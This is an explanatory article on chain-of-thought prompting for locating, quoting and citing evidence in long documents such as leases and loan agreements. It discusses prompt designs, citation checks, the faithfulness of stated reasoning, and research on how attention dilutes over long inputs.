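# Chain-of-thought prompting for finding evidence and answering questions in long documents

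## What it means to answer from a long document and show the evidence

Chain-of-thought prompting is the practice of telling a language model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. People who use it on a long document, such as a contract or an annual report, usually ask the model to find the passages that bear on the question, quote them with page numbers, reason from the quotations and check the result before answering. They hope that the answer will be right more often and that they can verify it without reading the whole document. However, a model can become more accurate without becoming easier to check, and it can quote the document accurately even when the quotations had nothing to do with how it reached its answer.

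### How much text a model can take in

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once. The document, the question, and the model's reply, including its reasoning, all have to fit inside it.

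Context windows have grown from a few dozen tokens at most in early models to several hundred in Google's BERT, thousands in OpenAI's GPT-3, and a million or even ten million in recent models, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). About a million is now common among leading models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input may take up at most 922,000 (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra* model page). Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, has a window of one million (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.1*), and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts 1,048,576 tokens of input (Google, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* specifications). The same model's window can also vary by product. Claude Fable 5 has a million tokens in Anthropic's coding tool and half that in ordinary chat (Anthropic, *How large is the context window on paid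 Claude plans?*).

How many pages fit in a context window depends heavily on how much text each page holds. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text, or 400 tokens a page, so a million tokens would hold 2,500 pages. The 273 long PDF documents in *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) average 51 pages and 24,561 tokens of text, or about 480 tokens a page. But in its guidance on PDF files, Anthropic allows 1,500 to 3,000 text tokens a page, and at that rate a million tokens hold only about 330 to 670 pages. A 300-page file might therefore come to anywhere from 120,000 to 900,000 tokens, and at the upper end it would nearly fill a million-token window before the model writes anything. Companies also split text into tokens somewhat differently, so all these conversions are rough. The number of pages can also be limited separately. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*,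 one request may include up to 600 PDF pages, or 100 on models with a 200,000-token window.

A model may not use a document well even if it fits in the context window. Anthropic warns customers that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, an effect it calls "context rot". Explanations for the decline involve how models distribute attention over their input, which later theory and measurements address.

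### Written steps, asked for and unasked

The technique became widely known through a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues at Google, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a handful of worked examples into the prompt, each with a question, a solution in a few plain sentences and an answer. Large models then imitated the pattern on new questions. On a collection of school arithmetic problems, Google's PaLM model went from solving about 18% to about 57% without any retraining. A language model produces text one token at a time, each based on all the text before it, so each step it writes becomes input for what follows.

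The text of these steps is the reasoning trace. In 2022 a user had to ask for one. A reasoning model is trained to write a trace without being asked, and most leading models are now reasoning models. Anthropic describes the thinking of Claude Fable 5.1 as always on. OpenAI offers five levels of reasoning effort for GPT-6 Astra, from low to max, none of which turns reasoning off. Gemini 3 models think by default, at the high setting unless a developer chooses otherwise, according to Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*. This complicates the old experiment of comparing answers with and without written steps. On many current models a researcher can only compare more reasoning with less, or the model's usual reasoning with the steps that a prompt prescribes.

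The user may not see the trace, either. Google's models write out full thoughts, but the developer interface returns only a summary. The apparent reasoning on the screen may be that summary, or it may be steps the model wrote in its visible answer after the trace ended.

### The four parts of the task

Suppose a tenant has a 300-page file of lease papers and asks a model for the last day to give notice. Under a clause on page 12, the lease ends on 31 December 2027 but renews for five years unless the tenant gives six months' notice. An amendment on page 241 lengthens the notice period to nine months, so the right answer is 31 March 2027.

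The two passages are the evidence, meaning the passages, pages or regions of a document needed to support an answer. All the other text is a distractor, and distractors cause trouble when they resemble evidence, as the notice clause of a parking agreement in the same file does. The tenant's question is a multi-hop question because answering it requires combining two separate facts. To answer it and show the evidence, the model has to locate the passages, quote or cite them, reason from them and check the result.

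Each part can fail even when the others succeed. Suppose the model finds page 12 but misses page 241. It quotes page 12 word for word, counts back six months correctly, and confirms that its quotation matches the page. It answers 30 June 2027, and a tenant who relies on that date gives notice three months late. The model might instead find both passages and give the right date but cite page 214, which has nothing about notice. Or it might quote both passages correctly but miscount, giving 30 April as the date nine months before the end of December. Checking can also introduce an error into a correct draft, if the model rereads page 12, takes the six months there for the rule in force, and changes the right date to a wrong one.

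A perfect check would have caught the other three mistakes, but real checks catch fewer kinds of mistakes. For example, comparing each quotation with its page reveals the wrong page number but not an amendment that the model never found.

Feng and colleagues built DocScope to measure such failures separately. A model receives a complete PDF and a question, and must return the evidence pages, boxes around the relevant regions, the facts it took from them and an answer. Thirteen human annotators prepared the correct version of each. Of the 1,124 questions, 649 need evidence from more than one page and 78 have no answer in the document. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the most questions correctly, 78.9%. It scored 87.6 out of 100 for naming pages, on a measure that penalises both wrong pages and missing ones, but 39.7 on the strict version of the same measure for regions. GPT-5.4 had the best region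 score, 57.4, but the lowest answer accuracy of the six proprietary models, 62.7%, so models that are better at locating evidence are evidently not always better at answering.

No model in the study had a complete chain of evidence for more than 29% of its correct answers. This standard is demanding, because one imprecise box breaks the chain, and a model may read a table correctly but still draw the box badly. The models are also older than those named above. Even so, the result shows why researchers report joint accuracy, the share of questions on which both the answer and the required citations are correct. No model answered more than about 79% of the answerable questions correctly, so joint accuracy on those questions cannot have exceeded about 23% by this strict standard.

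### Source support and causal faithfulness

A claim has source support when the passage cited for it exists and backs it up. The tenant can check this by turning to page 241 and comparing the passage with the claim. Auditors have built several citation metrics on the same comparison.

Causal faithfulness means that the answer depends on the cited evidence and stated reasoning, so that changing them changes the answer. Comparing claims with passages cannot establish this, so a tester has to intervene, for instance by altering the amendment from nine months to twelve and asking again. If the answer changes to 31 December 2026, it depended on the amendment. If the model repeats 31 March 2027, the date came from somewhere else, even if the original citation was accurate. The tester can check the reasoning in a similar way by changing a step in the trace, letting the model continue from there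 and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly.

A model may answer from its training instead of the document. If asked for a famous company's revenue with the annual report attached, it may recall a figure from training and then look for a page that contains it. The citation will be accurate, but the model will not have used that page to find the answer. Some test designers try to prevent this. Feng and colleagues gave their draft questions to six frontier models without the documents and discarded those the models could answer. ∞Bench, which includes questions about whole novels, replaces the names of main characters so that a model can't just recall the plot, according to Mai and Attia's *HELM Long Context*.

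Asking a reasoning model for quotations first and the answer last does not ensure that it based the answer on those quotations. The model may have chosen an answer in its reasoning trace before it wrote the first visible quotation.

A citation can also be causally faithful without supporting the answer. A model asked about the lease may take the date entirely from a clause in the parking agreement and cite that clause. Changing the clause would change the answer, but the clause does not support a claim about the lease, so the answer may be wrong.

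Source support saves time for the reader of a 300-page lease file, who can check two cited pages instead of reading all evening. But it covers only the claims the reader looks up, and people who ask fifty questions will not look up every answer. For the rest, they are trusting the model's procedure. A few successful checks are some reason to expect the model to notice an unusual clause elsewhere, but only if its answers come from the document. A model that answers from what leases generally provide will pass checks on ordinary clauses and get unusual ones wrong, and the unusual clauses are often the reason for consulting the file. If the answer also depends on the stated steps, a reader who finds a mistake in one step can expect that correcting it will correct the answer.

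### Reading everything or searching first

All of this assumes that the model has the whole document in its window. Under retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step first selects passages, and the model answers only from those. Developers adopted RAG when windows were small, and it is still in use. Anthropic's "projects" feature, which lets users keep files for repeated questions, loads only the content that its search selects as relevant. If the search misses page 241, the model never sees the amendment, and instructing it to reason carefully won't help. Giving the model the whole document removes that risk, but the model must then find two passages among 300 pages of distractors. It also costs more. At OpenAI's list prices for GPT-6 Astra, each reading of a 120,000-token file costs $1.20 and each reading of a 900,000-token file costs $18, because the input rate doubles for prompts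 above 272,000 tokens. Storing the file between questions lowers the price considerably.

### Needle tests, multi-hop tests and the short inputs of early research

The simplest way to find out whether a model can use a long input is a needle test, which hides a known fact in long filler text and asks a question that depends on it. As Google Cloud describes the procedure, the tester repeats this with different text lengths and with the fact at different depths, then averages the scores. Google's *Long context* reports about 99% accuracy for its models with a single needle and lower accuracy with several. Google suggests that someone who needs 100 facts at 99% accuracy would probably have to send 100 separate requests.

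A high score on finding one needle is thus weak evidence that a model can answer the question about the lease. A random statement tends to stand out from its surroundings, whereas the amendment on page 241 looks like any other page of legal text, and the model also needs page 12. For this reason, Mai and Attia used harder tasks when they compared ten models at Stanford. Two of the tasks come from RULER, which mixes the passages needed to answer a question with distractor passages from the same collection and adds more distractors to lengthen the input. One of these tasks has single-hop questions, which can be answered from one passage, and the other has multi-hop questions. In another task, the model reads a long conversation containing several identical requests, for example for a poem about tapirs, and has to reproduce the second poem. They kept the inputs to about 128,000 tokens so that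 every model could take them, although the models' advertised windows ran from 300,000 to ten million tokens.

Little of the early research on written reasoning resembled this. The arithmetic problems in the 2022 experiments are only a few sentences long, partly because context windows were small and the worked examples had to share the space with the question. Short problems also suited the researchers' aims. When a problem states every fact it requires and the answer is a single number, a wrong answer probably comes from faulty reasoning, and grading is easy. The gain from 18% to 57% therefore concerns only one part of the task, reasoning from facts stated in the problem. With a 300-page file, the model has to find those facts first, and every step it writes adds to an already long input.

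## How step-by-step prompts are adapted to long documents

A prompt for a long document, unlike the arithmetic prompts of 2022, has to cover how the model finds and records evidence and what it does when it finds none. Researchers and developers have produced six main designs: reasoning before the answer, line citations without reasoning, reasoning with citations, exact quotations followed by reasoning, a question split into parts with a quotation for each, and a final check of every claim. The designs differ in what the model has to write and in which mistakes a reader or a program can catch.

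An invented 240-page loan agreement illustrates the differences. A bank's analyst wants to know whether a company will stay within its leverage limit on 31 December 2027. The company forecasts borrowings of $320 million, lease liabilities of $40 million and annual earnings of $100 million for that date. Page 12 defines the leverage ratio as borrowings, excluding lease liabilities, divided by earnings. A table on page 187 caps the ratio at 4.0 at the end of 2026, 3.5 at the end of 2027 and 3.0 at the end of 2028. An amendment on page 231 counts lease liabilities as borrowings from 1 January 2027. The correct ratio is 360 divided by 100, or 3.6, so the company would breach the limit. An analyst who missed the amendment would calculate 3.2 and wrongly conclude that the company will stay within it.

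### Reasoning, line numbers or both

The simplest design is the 2022 technique with a document attached. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) includes the wording of prompts tested on inputs of 10,000 to a million characters. The plain-reasoning prompt includes a warning that the model may have to infer details the text does not state. The model must explain its reasoning in at most three sentences, then give the answer on a separate line. For the loan agreement, it might write that lease liabilities count from 2027, that the ratio is 3.6 and that the limit is 3.5, followed by "No". A program can isolate the last line and compare it with a known answer. But the output doesn't show where the 3.5 came from, so the analyst would have to search the agreement for it.

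In the citation-only version, the model writes no reasoning. The researchers number every line of the text beforehand. The model must then return the numbers of "all lines the answer is based on", together with the answer, in JSON, a standard format that programs can read. If the loan agreement has 45 lines a page, the output might be:

`{"lines": [512, 8390, 10360], "answer": "No"}`

The model at least cites line numbers as evidence before it writes its answer. A program can check the format, confirm that the agreement has a line 10,360, and display the three cited lines next to the answer. It can't check whether those lines support the answer unless someone has marked the correct lines in advance, as Banerjee and colleagues did. Even then, a model could satisfy their strict measure for questions about news articles by citing far too many lines, because the measure requires every correct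 line but does not penalise extra ones.

Line-number citations can also leave out part of the argument. In one test, the model has to name the character who cannot eat brandade. The answer is Stuart, and the correct citation is line 1,284, where he mentions that he has been vegan for years. The text never explains that brandade is made with fish, so the model has to supply that fact from its training. A reader who doesn't know the dish can't see how line 1,284 supports the answer.

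Adding reasoning to the citations fills this gap by letting a reader follow the argument from the cited lines to the answer. The model writes up to three sentences of reasoning, then the same line numbers and answer. These sentences can state that brandade contains fish, or that lease liabilities bring the company's borrowings to $360 million. A program can still check only what it could check before, because whether the reasoning follows from the lines depends on what they mean.

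The wording of these prompts differs in several ways at once, which matters when comparing their scores. Both citation prompts limit the model to information from the text and allow it to answer "NA" if the text does not contain the answer. The plain-reasoning prompt has neither rule, so if the citation prompts produce more accurate answers, these rules may be part of the reason.

Developers also have to decide what a citation should point to. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* compares whole documents, blocks such as a contract paragraph, and ranges of lines. It recommends blocks for most systems because line ranges are harder for the model to get right, while a citation of a whole document is too vague. It also advises developers to give each block a stable label and to use a citation format close to the one OpenAI's models were trained on. Unfamiliar formats lead to more errors, especially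 at low reasoning effort or on complex tasks, where the model uses most of its reasoning on the problem itself. OpenAI's code for extracting citations from an answer checks that a label has the right form, but not that the document contains it, so developers have to add that check.

### Quoting before reasoning

With a quote-first prompt, the model copies exact passages and then reasons from the copies. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives an example that uses a patient's medical records. The model first puts quotations relevant to the symptoms in a section tagged "quotes", then uses them to write a second section listing information that would help the doctor. Anthropic says quoting helps the model focus on the relevant content and ignore the rest. In the loan agreement, quoting would also bring together passages up to 219 pages apart.

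In *LongR* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model can quote throughout its reasoning instead of putting all its quotations at the start, so it can read, reason and then look for something else. The system prompt is nearly the same as the one used for comparison, but adds a sentence permitting the model to quote exact snippets while it reasons and a sample format with the quoted text in square brackets. A program then extracts the bracketed text. Quoting during reasoning suits a question like the analyst's, since the need to look for amendments may become clear only after the model has read the definition. The square brackets could cause trouble in contracts, though, because lawyers also use them.

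Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Matters*, combined quoting with splitting the question. Their model has to break the question down, copy up to ten excerpts, each with a numbered label, and derive a conclusion from them. It returns the whole argument in one field and a short answer in another. The loan agreement question could sensibly be split into three: how the agreement defines the ratio, what the limit is at the end of 2027, and whether any later provision changes either of them. The third question leads the model to page 231. Without it, the model could answer the first two correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

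The excerpts have to match the document exactly so that a program can search for each one in the text. This check is fast, takes little compute, and catches invented quotations. It also rejects excerpts with harmless differences, such as a word that the PDF hyphenates at the end of a line, unless the developer cleans these up first. A match does not prove that the excerpt is on the cited page, because contracts repeat wording, and an excerpt as short as "3.5" could match in many places.

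A quotation can also be exact but end too early. One of OpenAI's sample documents requires thirty days' written notice to end a service agreement, unless a customer's addendum overrides this. Quoting only the words before "unless" would pass the check but be misleading.

Exact copying is also easy to get wrong. Zhu and colleagues included two worked examples in their prompt, and the second breaks their own rule by changing the wording. It presents "Houston Baptist University was founded in 1960" as an excerpt, but the sentence in the text is "It was founded in 1960". Replacing the pronoun with the name makes the quotation clearer, but it no longer matches the text. Models imitate worked examples, so this one may have led them to make the same kind of change.

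### One good trace and two bad ones

A prompt that combines splitting, quoting and page numbers could follow the loan agreement with these instructions:

> Break the question into the parts you need to answer. For each part, copy the exact words that answer it and give the page. Include any later provision that changes a passage you have quoted. Then show the calculation and state your conclusion.

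A good response would read as follows:

> The agreement defines the ratio on page 12: "Leverage Ratio means Borrowings (excluding lease liabilities) divided by Earnings for the preceding twelve months." Page 187 gives the limit for the date in question: "31 December 2027: 3.5". Page 231 amends the definition: "From 1 January 2027, Borrowings shall include lease liabilities for the purpose of the Leverage Ratio." The amendment applies on 31 December 2027, so borrowings are 320 + 40 = 360 and the ratio is 360 / 100 = 3.6, which is above 3.5. The answer is no, the company will exceed the limit.

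The analyst can verify this by looking at three pages. The next response is just as tidy but wrong:

> Page 12: "Leverage Ratio means Borrowings (excluding lease liabilities) divided by Earnings for the preceding twelve months."
>
> Page 187: "31 December 2027: 3.5".
>
> Excluding lease liabilities, the ratio is 320 / 100 = 3.2, which is below 3.5.
>
> Answer: Yes, the company will stay within the limit.

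Both quotations are exact, the page numbers are right and the arithmetic is correct. The model never found the amendment, and nothing in the response hints that it exists. The third response has the opposite problem:

> Page 12: "Leverage Ratio means Borrowings (including lease liabilities) divided by Earnings for the preceding twelve months."
>
> Page 187: "31 December 2027: 3.5".
>
> The ratio is (320 + 40) / 100 = 3.6, which is above 3.5.
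>
> Answer: No, the company will exceed the limit.

Here the model has merged the amendment into the definition, changing "excluding" to "including". The answer is right, but page 12 contains the opposite of what the model quotes, and the response never mentions page 231, which the analyst needs to see.

A program that compares quotations with the text would accept the wrong answer, because its quotations match, and reject the right one, because it alters a quotation. The program works as intended in both cases, since an analyst shouldn't have to rely on an altered quotation. But a label such as "all quotations verified" would make the wrong answer look more reliable than it is.

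Zhu and colleagues used these string-matching checks to select training examples, and they also had a model score each argument from 1 to 100 for its logic, its reliance on the excerpts and its brevity. To keep the cost down, that model receives the question and the argument but not the document, so it would probably give a high score to the response that misses the amendment. The researchers could still have discarded that response because they already knew the correct answer to every training question, whereas the analyst doesn't know the answer in advance.

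### Checking each claim and admitting that the answer is missing

The last design adds a review. After drafting an answer, the model goes through its claims, names the passage that supports each one, corrects or deletes the claims that have no support, and only then writes the final version. Anthropic suggests ending a prompt with a sentence such as "Before you finish, verify your answer against [test criteria]". For a long document, the criteria might be:

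> For each claim, give the page and the exact words that support it. Search for later provisions that change those words. Remove any claim you cannot support. If the agreement does not answer the question, write "not in the document".

The second sentence matters most in this example because a review that only checks claims against their cited passages would not catch the missed amendment.

A program can confirm that the review lists every quotation and that each one matches the text, but it can't confirm that the model reread the passages, because a model can write "supported" next to every claim without doing so. Anthropic reports that asking a model to check its own work catches errors reliably, especially in coding and mathematics. However, it advises removing such requests for Claude Opus 5, which checks its work unprompted and may check too much if also told to. Intervention tests give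 a better idea of whether the instruction works on documents.

Anthropic also describes a version in which drafting, reviewing and revising are three separate requests. This costs more, but the developer can inspect the draft and see what the review changed. When the model does all three steps in one response, a reader may never see the draft.

A small addition to the prompt can allow the model to say that the answer is missing. If the analyst asks for the limit at the end of 2030, which the table on page 187 doesn't include, a model without this option might extend the pattern to 2.0. Banerjee and colleagues tell the model to answer "NA" in such cases. Anthropic's *Long context window tips*, written for the Claude 3 models, gives a stricter rule that the model should answer only if it has found relevant quotations. A fixed phrase such as "NA" is easy to detect with a program, but it doesn't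 show whether the document lacks the answer or the model failed to find it.

Models that are allowed to answer "not in the document" sometimes do so when the document contains the answer. In a test by Banerjee and colleagues with sets of 11 research papers, models that received all the papers declined 13–18% of the questions that had answers. A "not in the document" response is therefore worth checking when a lot depends on it. A developer could require the model to list the sections it considered relevant, which would give the analyst somewhere to start.

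### Earlier prompts for short texts

Several of these ideas appeared in papers from 2024, on much shorter inputs. In *Chain-of-Thought Improves Text Generation with Citations in Large Language Models*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave models a worked example with four steps. The model selects the relevant documents, writes a cited statement from each, merges statements that make the same point while keeping all their citations, and arranges the resulting statements into an answer. On one set of factual questions, replacing these steps with an ordinary worked example lowered the citation precision of Meta's Llama 2 70B from 69.8% to 58.9%. Citation precision is roughly the share of a model's citations that help to support a sentence. In the basic setting, the model received three documents per question. Its context window was only 4,096 tokens, and some of the other models had half that.

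The exact wording also affected scores. Ji and colleagues described the same four steps in five ways and got quite different scores. A result for one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how well another prompt with the same design will work.

They also wrote a program that finds sentences without a citation and sends them back to the model to add one. With the four-step prompt, about 0.5% to 4.5% of statements in one dataset needed this, so the repair added little computation. The repair sometimes made answers worse. When a model wrote that it could not answer from the documents provided, the repair step tended to cite all of them. In another case, the model had stopped after "Therefore, the answer is that", and the repair step finished the sentence with a number of state parks in Virginia and three citations. A program that requires a citation for every sentence needs an exception for sentences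 that report missing evidence.

*CoTAR* (Berchansky, Fleischer and colleagues, 2024) tested having a model list the relevant passage numbers, summarise what each passage contributes, or copy the exact words it would need before writing an answer with marked quotations. GPT-4's score for quotations taken directly from the cited passage rose from 81 to 90 when it copied the exact words first, and fell to 70 when it wrote summaries first. This supports requiring exact text from the start, because a model that has paraphrased a clause may then quote its own paraphrase. The inputs were short lists of passages, with two to five in the paper's worked examples.

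*Chain of Evidences and Evidence to Generate* (Parvez, 2024) uses the simplest wording. It replaces the usual request to think step by step with one to "generate the answer with evidence and explanation". For longer inputs, it adds a second pass, in which the model reads only the evidence and explanation from the first pass and answers again. On multi-hop questions with two relevant documents and eight distractors, ChatGPT gave exactly correct answers 47.1% of the time with the two passes, up from 43.4% with ordinary step-by-step prompting.

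Those inputs averaged 1,106 tokens, about a hundredth of the loan agreement's length, assuming 480 tokens a page. The second pass ensures that the final answer comes from a short text that the analyst can also read, but it can't recover an amendment that the first pass missed. The model may also paraphrase the evidence, and then a program can't match it against the document.

### What developers advise

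Since its early models, Anthropic has recommended putting the document before the question. After testing Claude 2 on long documents, it recommended many worked examples and a scratchpad, a space for notes before the answer. It also stressed putting the instructions at the end of the prompt, where the model would recall them best. Anthropic later reported that putting the question at the end could improve responses by up to 30% in tests, especially for complex inputs with several documents.

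For inputs of 20,000 tokens or more, Anthropic's current guidance still puts the documents at the top, each tagged with its source, and the question, instructions and examples below them. Anthropic still recommends asking the model for relevant quotations before the main task.

Anthropic's advice on reasoning has changed more. It still suggests asking for step-by-step reasoning when a model's reasoning trace is turned off, but several recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, may decline a request to write out their reasoning. Anthropic has also found that a general instruction such as "think thoroughly" often leads to better reasoning than a detailed plan written by a person.

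This seems to weaken the case for the more elaborate designs, but they also help the reader. The analyst needs the three quotations and the calculation even if writing them doesn't make the model more accurate. With these models, it makes sense for the prompt to specify only what the visible answer should contain, which is the quotations with their pages, the calculation and the conclusion, and not how the model should reason in its trace.

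OpenAI's advice is mostly about the form of citations. It recommends choosing what to cite and telling the model where to place citations, when not to cite, and what to do when it finds no support. Under one of its sample rules, the model should cite both sides when sources disagree and describe the disagreement. In the loan agreement, this would help the analyst notice the amendment, provided the model has found it. OpenAI's sample instructions put each citation after the sentence it supports, so a model following them writes the claim before the citation instead of quoting first.

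OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* contains no advice on where to put the question or whether to ask for quotations first. It does describe a change to OpenAI's developer interface, which now adds the top-level instructions after the input for GPT-6.2 models. A developer who supplies the loan agreement as input and the citation rules as instructions will therefore get the order that Anthropic recommends.

Putting the document first can also save money. OpenAI charges less when it can reuse stored work, which it can do only for the part of a prompt that stays the same from the beginning. If the analyst asks fifty questions about one agreement, the agreement should come before the question, because a new question at the top would prevent OpenAI from reusing its work on the agreement.

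OpenAI also suggests telling the model to write its final answer from scratch for the reader, and not to "copy or closely paraphrase" its reasoning. The steps an analyst reads in such an answer are therefore an argument for the conclusion, and may differ from the steps the model took to reach it.

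## Theory and attention measurements on why length matters

To quote the amendment on page 231 of the loan agreement, a model first has to pick it out of about 115,000 tokens of similar text. It does this through attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Researchers have used the mathematics of attention to argue that the other text in a long input outweighs the evidence, and that writing more reasoning steps may not correct this. Measurements inside models support part of this argument.

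### How attention shares out a fixed budget

For every token in the window, the model produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query represents the kind of information that would be useful at that point in the text. The key represents what the token can be matched on, and the value is the information it passes along. The model computes each list by multiplying its internal representation of the token by a matrix learned in training.

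To write the next token, the model compares the current query with the key of every earlier token. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the list's length. The result is a score, which is higher when query and key match better. A function called softmax then converts the scores into shares by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

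share of a token = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

The shares add up to 1, so a token can gain attention only if others lose it. The output is an average of all the values, weighted by these shares.

Suppose the evidence is a single token with a score of 5, and three other tokens score 3, 1 and 0. The evidence gets 86% of the attention. Adding nine more tokens with a score of 3 lowers its share to 42%, although its score is unchanged. Adding a thousand tokens with a score of −5 instead would lower it only to 83%. How much the share falls depends on how many tokens are added and how well they match the query.

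A real model does this many times. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba that appears in several of these studies, has 36 layers, and each layer has many attention heads, each with its own queries and keys. One head can place most of its attention on the evidence while most of the others place little or none there.

### The dilution bound

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, derived a ceiling on the evidence's share. Let the evidence have score s, and suppose that at least m distractor tokens score within D of it. The evidence adds e^s to the softmax total, and each of these distractors adds at least e^(s − D). The total is then at least e^s × (1 + m e^(−D)), and dividing e^s by it gives the bound:

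share of the evidence ≤ 1 / (1 + m e^(−D))

If D is 5, the evidence can outweigh any single distractor by at most 148 to 1. But 10,000 distractors together outweigh the evidence by at least 67 to 1, so the evidence gets at most about 1.5% of the attention. Doubling the number of distractors would roughly halve that maximum.

Bansal and colleagues also calculated that, in a text of T tokens, the evidence is certain to get at least 90% of the attention if its score exceeds every other score by the natural logarithm of 9 × (T − 1). This required margin is about 9.1 at 1,000 tokens, 13.7 at 100,000 and 16.0 at a million. It grows slowly, by 2.3 for each tenfold increase in length, but the model's weights stay the same however long the document is, so nothing in the calculation widens the evidence's actual margin to match.

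This margin covers the worst case, in which every other token scores exactly that far below the evidence. Most of a loan agreement matches the query less closely than that. When the query concerns borrowings, boilerplate about notices and governing law should score far below the amendment, so a smaller margin would be enough. The number of near matches in a real document has to be measured, because the bound only describes their effect on attention.

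### Steps that never reach the evidence

The same researchers extended the argument to written reasoning. Each step the model writes is computed from a weighted average of earlier values, so in the layer they analyse, a step can contain the evidence only in proportion to the attention the evidence receives. If the amendment receives 1.5% of the attention at every step, each step consists almost entirely of other material, and the final answer can draw little information about the amendment from those steps, however strongly it attends to them. The researchers conclude that more steps can't help much "unless some intermediate token first assigns non-trivial attention" to the evidence.

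They tested this with two artificial tasks. In the first, they planted a one-line bug in the code of OLMo, an open language model, described the symptoms and asked for the file and line. In the second, they generated a log of transfers between bank accounts with one error, such as a negative balance or a payment applied twice, and asked for the type of error and the transaction number. They lengthened the input by adding code or transactions. For Qwen3-4B, they also recorded the share of attention that went to the correct lines, averaged over all layers and heads.

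| Task | Input tokens | Attention on the correct lines | Accuracy with written reasoning | Accuracy with adjusted queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code bug | 512 | 0.64 | 50.0% | 45.7% |
| Code bug | 2,050 | 0.38 | 21.6% | 41.6% |
| Code bug | 10,000 | 0.12 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Bank log | 512 | 0.46 | 36.0% | 28.0% |
| Bank log | 2,536 | 0.22 | 6.0% | 14.4% |
| Bank log | 9,560 | 0.04 | 1.0% | 8.4% |

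Attention and accuracy fell together as inputs grew longer. Written reasoning was more accurate than direct answers on short inputs, but this advantage almost disappeared on the longest ones. The last column shows results for the researchers' remedy. After the model has read the input, they briefly train it on random excerpts from that input, changing only the matrices that produce queries. The remedy did worse than written reasoning at 512 tokens but better at every greater length. At 10,000 tokens of code, it also raised attention on the bug from 0.12 to 0.35.

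The bank log is a poor test of document lookup, however. No query can match "the wrong transaction" directly, because the model has to do the arithmetic to detect an error such as a bad subtraction. A longer log therefore adds more arithmetic to check as well as more distractors. The model also had a fixed reasoning budget of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, so it could not have copied out the longest log even once. Some of the decline may have occurred because the model did not finish checking.

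In the same study, written reasoning usually helped on more realistic material. Qwen3-8B's average on LongBench-v2, a collection of long-document tasks, rose from 32.3 to 42.3 with reasoning and to 48.8 with adjusted queries. On multi-hop questions from the MuSiQue dataset, reasoning raised the same model's score from 22.5 to 43.9 but lowered the smaller Qwen3-4B's from 17.1 to 7.5. Given the gains, the theory can't mean that written steps are useless on long inputs.

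### What a new step can look for

The theory analyses a single attention layer, and it does not rule out that a written step can change what the model searches for. Although the weights are fixed, the model computes each query from the text so far. The analyst's question about the leverage limit shares little wording with the amendment on page 231. Once the model has written that page 12 excludes lease liabilities from borrowings, its next query may match a passage stating that borrowings "shall include lease liabilities". If the model then copies that passage, the answer can draw on the copy a few lines away as well as on the original.

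*Counting on Thinking* (2026) reports a trial in which Google's Gemma-4-E2B had to count letters in a sequence of 20. As the model reasoned, its attention moved from letter to letter, then went through the sequence again when it rechecked. In selected examples, it attended to its written counts when giving the final answer. A sequence of 20 letters is too short to dilute attention, so this shows only that written steps can guide attention and store results for the answer.

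*DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which Qwen3-8B had to find the route from one point to another using a list of links between points. Each point on the route has one outgoing link, so at each step the model only has to look up the next link and write it down, which supplies the exact query for the following step. Yet accuracy on a single step in the middle of the route fell from over 90% on short lists to about 20% at 32,000 tokens.

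Ye and colleagues examined the 1–2% of attention heads that specialise in finding relevant text. At most steps, these heads still ranked the right link among the top 5% of all links, but the attention it received fell sharply, along with accuracy. So the written steps produced useful queries, but dilution weakened their effect. The top 5% is a loose standard, however, since it would include 100 links in a list of 2,000 when the model needs only one.

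To test whether the weak attention was causing the errors, the researchers increased every head's attention to the tokens that the specialised heads rated highest at each step. Without any training, scores on two long-document benchmarks rose by up to 25% in relative terms at 128,000 tokens. This is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation between attention and accuracy. However, the intervention changes the model's internal calculations, which a prompt cannot do directly.

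### Wrong answers from evidence the model can recite

Dilution concerns finding the evidence. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested how input length affects performance when the model can find the evidence. They used short tasks in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, plus one in which the model adds up three of fifty listed numbers. They put the facts at the start of the input and the question at the end, separated by up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays. In a separate run, they told the model to repeat the facts and the question word for word, and counted any deviation as a failure.

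The reported losses in accuracy range from 13.9% to 85%. The contrast between retrieval and accuracy was greatest on the adding task. With 30,000 tokens of essays, Mistral-7B could still recite the facts exactly in 99% of cases, but its accuracy fell from 68% to 2%. Llama-3.1-8B recited 97% of the general-knowledge questions exactly with or without the essays, while its accuracy on them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. However, Mistral's recitation of the general-knowledge questions dropped by 28.9 points at the greatest length.

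These results also don't prove that the model was attending to the evidence when it answered. Reciting is a form of step-by-step writing, in which each copied word helps the model locate the next. For the general-knowledge questions, the model had to give an option number immediately, without reciting anything. A model might be able to recite the facts but fail to answer these questions because its attention was spread too thinly to use the facts in a single step. If so, the experiment supports having the model write down its evidence.

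Two further tests count against dilution as the whole explanation. Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell, by 48 points for Llama on the adding task. They then masked the filler, which removed it from the softmax total so that it could not take attention from the evidence, but left the evidence just as far from the question. Llama's accuracy on the adding task still fell by 50 points with 30,000 masked tokens.

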